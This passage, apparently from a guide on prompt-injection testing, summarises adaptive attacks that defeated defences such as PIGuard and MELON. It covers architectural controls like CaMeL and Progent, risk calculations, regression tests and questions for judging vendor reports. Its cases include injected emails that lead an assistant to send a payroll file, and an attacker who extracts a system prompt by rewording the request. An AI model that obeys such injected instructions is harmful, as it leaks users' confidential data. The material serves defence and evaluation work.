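| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
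|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added a useless defence to that model and ran the fixed attack could have truthfully reported a success rate of zero. Some defences helped a little. PIGuard reduced the search's success rate on Gemini from 100 to 71 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74 to 39 per cent.

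Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent. Most submissions failed. In one challenge, only 0.4 per cent got past MELON, but those were enough to break it.

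These results don't measure how likely the payroll thieves are to succeed, because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, let their search see the detector's confidence score. They also chose not to study how hard each defence was to break. But when the search worked, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence. A criminal with his own copy of the assistant could easily make that many.

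*Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, also suggests that adapting an attack takes little effort. The researchers had AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, and write attacks tailored to them. Success rates rose by up to 50 to 60 per cent.

For the email company, this means that 0.5 per cent is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. The company can't use Nasr and colleagues' figures to adjust it upwards, because those figures come from other systems and other attacks. To find out how well the assistant resists attackers who adapt, the company has to pay for a test that includes them.

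### Have any defences held up since?

Later work has narrowed the scope of Nasr and colleagues' result more than it has disputed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that every architectural control fails. These controls sit outside the model and restrict what an agent can do, whatever the model has read. Nasr and colleagues left out one family of them, in which the agent settles on its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

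CaMeL, the best known of that family, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text but can't change the program. If the clerk asks for a summary of her mail, the program contains no step that sends anything, so an instruction hidden in the mail can't make it send anything. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own result that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, with no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop. An undefended agent completed 84 per cent.

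The protection depends on keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system of several CaMeL agents in which the email agent's planning model read an injected instruction directly. The instruction could then change the plan so that the system sent private information to the attacker.

Narisetty and colleagues tested another outside control, Progent, which checks each of the agent's actions against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack they designed to fool it did no better, at 2.6 per cent. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they used one small model and one handwritten attack, and their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. They acknowledge most of these limits, including that the attack may simply have been poor. The agent also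 completed only 27 per cent of its tasks with Progent, compared with 45 per cent without it.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, by Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), an even simpler control did better. It was a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the model's standing instructions, which held three secrets. An automated attacker tried to get the model to reveal them, sending ten attacks per round, and the filter let nothing through in a reported 15,000 attacks. None of the defences that relied on the model had failed completely after 25 rounds, but when tested alone, each had leaked nearly everything within 300 rounds.

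The filter and the grader both searched for the secrets' exact text, so the filter's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. If the model had spelled a secret backwards, the filter could have missed it and the grader would have recorded no leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. The more useful result for a buyer is that a 25-round test would have made several weak defences look fairly sound.

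Training has made some models much harder to attack, though how much harder depends on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 100 scenarios against teams of AI agents that shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. Weaker models broke Google's Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3 per cent of scenarios within 150 tries. Attacks run by Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 per cent within 150 tries and 34 per cent within 320. Against the same attacker, three leading models that anyone can download failed in 99 per cent of scenarios.

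The agents' goals were harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor, and Google had switched off its defences outside the model. A thief who wanted the payroll file from a finished product might therefore succeed less often. But the figures show why a resistance rate should be reported with the attacker's strength and number of tries. A rate can also become out of date without any change to the product, because criminals will eventually have better models too.

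### Combining a rate with a route

The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hidden instruction works in 2 per cent of the emails that contain it, and the assistant reads 100 such emails from the thieves. The probability that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the thieves have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

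The company then adds a confirmation step that requires the clerk to approve any attachment going outside the company. If she stops nine in ten of the injections that would otherwise succeed, the chance of a successful injection per read falls to 0.2 per cent. The chance of at least one success in 100 reads is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent.

| Figure | From adversarial testing | From an objectives-based exercise |
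|---|---|---|
| An injection works on 2% of reads | Yes, with enough repeats and varied wordings | No, because there are too few attempts |
| The assistant reads 100 of the emails | No, because the testers supply the emails themselves | Yes, roughly: how many get past the mail filters before somebody notices |
| The clerk stops nine in ten | No, unless the test includes clerks | Partly: a few decisions by somebody doing her normal work |
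| The defenders react to a warning | No | Yes |

The clerk's rejection rate is the hardest figure to get. If she rejected all three suspicious requests in the exercise, her long-run rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The company would need 29 rejections out of 29 to conclude that she stops at least nine in ten. It could collect that many by mixing harmless test requests into several clerks' ordinary work over a few months, but the result would be an average for the group.

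The calculation assumes that the reads are independent and equally likely to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes in their contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which fits a steady average rate, but their contestants kept changing their attacks and scenarios. As with the weak invoice cell, thieves who send a single wording 100 times could have a much lower chance of success than 87 per cent, or a higher one if they already know a wording that works.

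It also assumes that the clerk's decisions are independent of each other and of the injection. She might stop most strange requests but always approve one that names the company's auditor. Thieves who knew this would name the auditor every time, and their chance would return to 87 per cent. Narisetty and colleagues also warn of approval fatigue. If the clerk is so used to approving drafts that she stops only half of the bad ones, the thieves' chance is about 63 per cent.

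Finally, it assumes that nobody reacts. If the clerk instead reports the first request she rejects, and the defending team immediately blocks the thieves, the thieves succeed only if she approves the first injection that works. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.87, or about 9 per cent. Quick reporting would therefore halve the risk without any change to the assistant. Only a test that includes the defenders can show whether this would happen.

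### From a finding to a repair

The company first has to rate how severe each finding is. It should consider the damage, who could cause it, how reliably, and whether anyone would notice in time. Ranking findings by violation rate alone can put them in the wrong order. If the assistant approved a false payment in one run of 25 and leaked a routine price list in 20 of 25, the payment probably deserves attention first, since a single false payment could cost the company more than leaking all its price lists.

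The repair should then address the cause rather than the particular prompt. In one of Deep and colleagues' campaigns, a defence blocked a request for the "system prompt". The attacker asked for the "prompt instructions" instead and got a fragment, then nearly everything with its next refinement.

In the invoice attack, text in an attachment could make the assistant send a file while it was filing invoices. Filing never requires sending anything, so the engineers could have the mail program refuse all outgoing messages during that task, which would block the attack however it was worded. The company could also ask the supplier to train the model on the successful attacks, but 24 successes with one trick would do little to protect it against others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences trained on attacks often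 remain brittle because the examples cover too few strategies.

The phone call also needs a response that fixes the underlying faults. A warning about callers who claim to be auditors wouldn't cover a thief who claims to be from the tax office. One clerk could send the payroll file outside the company by herself, and she had doubts but didn't know whom to tell. Requiring a second approval and providing a phone number for reporting doubts would address both faults.

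The next job is to turn the thieves' route into regression tests, one for each step that the company can repeat:

- After every update, the engineers run the invoice attack in twenty wordings, including some they haven't used before.
- Every night, a program tries to send an invented payroll file through the outgoing filter and checks that the filter blocks it and raises an alarm.
- Every month, somebody measures how long an alarm waits before a person reads it. In the exercise it waited more than five hours.
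- Twice a year, a colleague phones a clerk with a false story, under agreed rules, to see whether she reports it.

A few runs can show that a repair has had some effect. The invoice attack used to work 96 per cent of the time, so if nothing had changed, the chance of it failing five times in a row would be one in ten million. Showing that it now works less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 runs without a success.

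Regression tests can't show whether the thieves would find another way in, so the company should eventually repeat the exercise. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of any defences. The contractors should therefore know about the second approval and try to get round it, perhaps by writing to the second approver in the clerk's name.

### Faults with no complete repair

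Prompt injection has no complete repair at present, and Narisetty and colleagues explain why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the surname, so the database can't mistake the surname for part of the command. Ordinary language has no fixed structure, so the same repair isn't available for prompt injection.

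The company can still limit the damage. Block advises companies to put access checks outside the AI and never rely on it to enforce them. The email company could have the mail program refuse to send the payroll file to any address except the auditor's, whatever the assistant requests. An injection might still manipulate the assistant, but the mail program wouldn't send the thieves the file.

Some tasks are harder to protect because the assistant has to act on what a stranger wrote, as when the clerk asks it to add any meeting requests to her calendar. Asking her to confirm each one brings back approval fatigue. Controls on actions also don't stop an injection that only changes what the assistant says. A false invoice could lead it to tell the clerk that a supplier has new bank details, and she might then make the payment herself.

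If some risk remains, the company can remove the feature, restrict it to senders it knows, or accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, a named person should sign for it and record when the decision will be reviewed and what would change it. Otherwise the finding may stay on a list of open faults until everybody assumes somebody else has dealt with it.

### Judging someone else's report

A buyer often has only a supplier's report to go on. These questions bring out most of the weaknesses:

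- Which version did the testers attack, with which settings and safeguards, and when?
- Which attacker did they emulate, or how did they choose their attacks?
- What counted as an attempt and as a success, and how often was the grader wrong?
- Could the attackers adapt, how many tries did they have, and what did they know about the defences?
- For each attack that failed, how many attempts reached the part under test?
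- What did the defenders notice, and how quickly?
- How many legitimate tasks did the product complete with its defences on?
- Who paid for the test, and do the testers sell the remedy?
- What did the company change afterwards, and did anybody test the change?

Few published reports answer all nine questions. An answer may be missing only because it is confidential, and the buyer can ask for it privately. If the supplier won't say how many tries the attackers had, the buyer should treat a low success rate as the success rate for a single try.

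Some critics suspect that much of this testing is for show, and the 2024 survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* asks in its subtitle whether red teaming is "security theater". The criticism is fair when a company presents a test as proof of safety. As Nasr and colleagues point out, when a defence passes an evaluation, the evaluation has only failed to prove that the defence is broken. A company can also choose weak attackers, stop early and publish a reassuring number without stating anything false.

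The charge is less convincing when a test leads to repairs. Block repaired several of the weaknesses that Pale Fire exposed, and OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's figure of under 4 per cent comes from GPT-Red too, so it may overstate the model's resistance, but people wrote the contest attacks that also failed.

The email company can keep the test from being just for show by deciding, before the contractors start, what it would do with a bad result. The managing director could write down which findings would make her switch off the assistant's ability to send attachments, and who could overrule her. If she can't think of any, the company shouldn't pay for the test.
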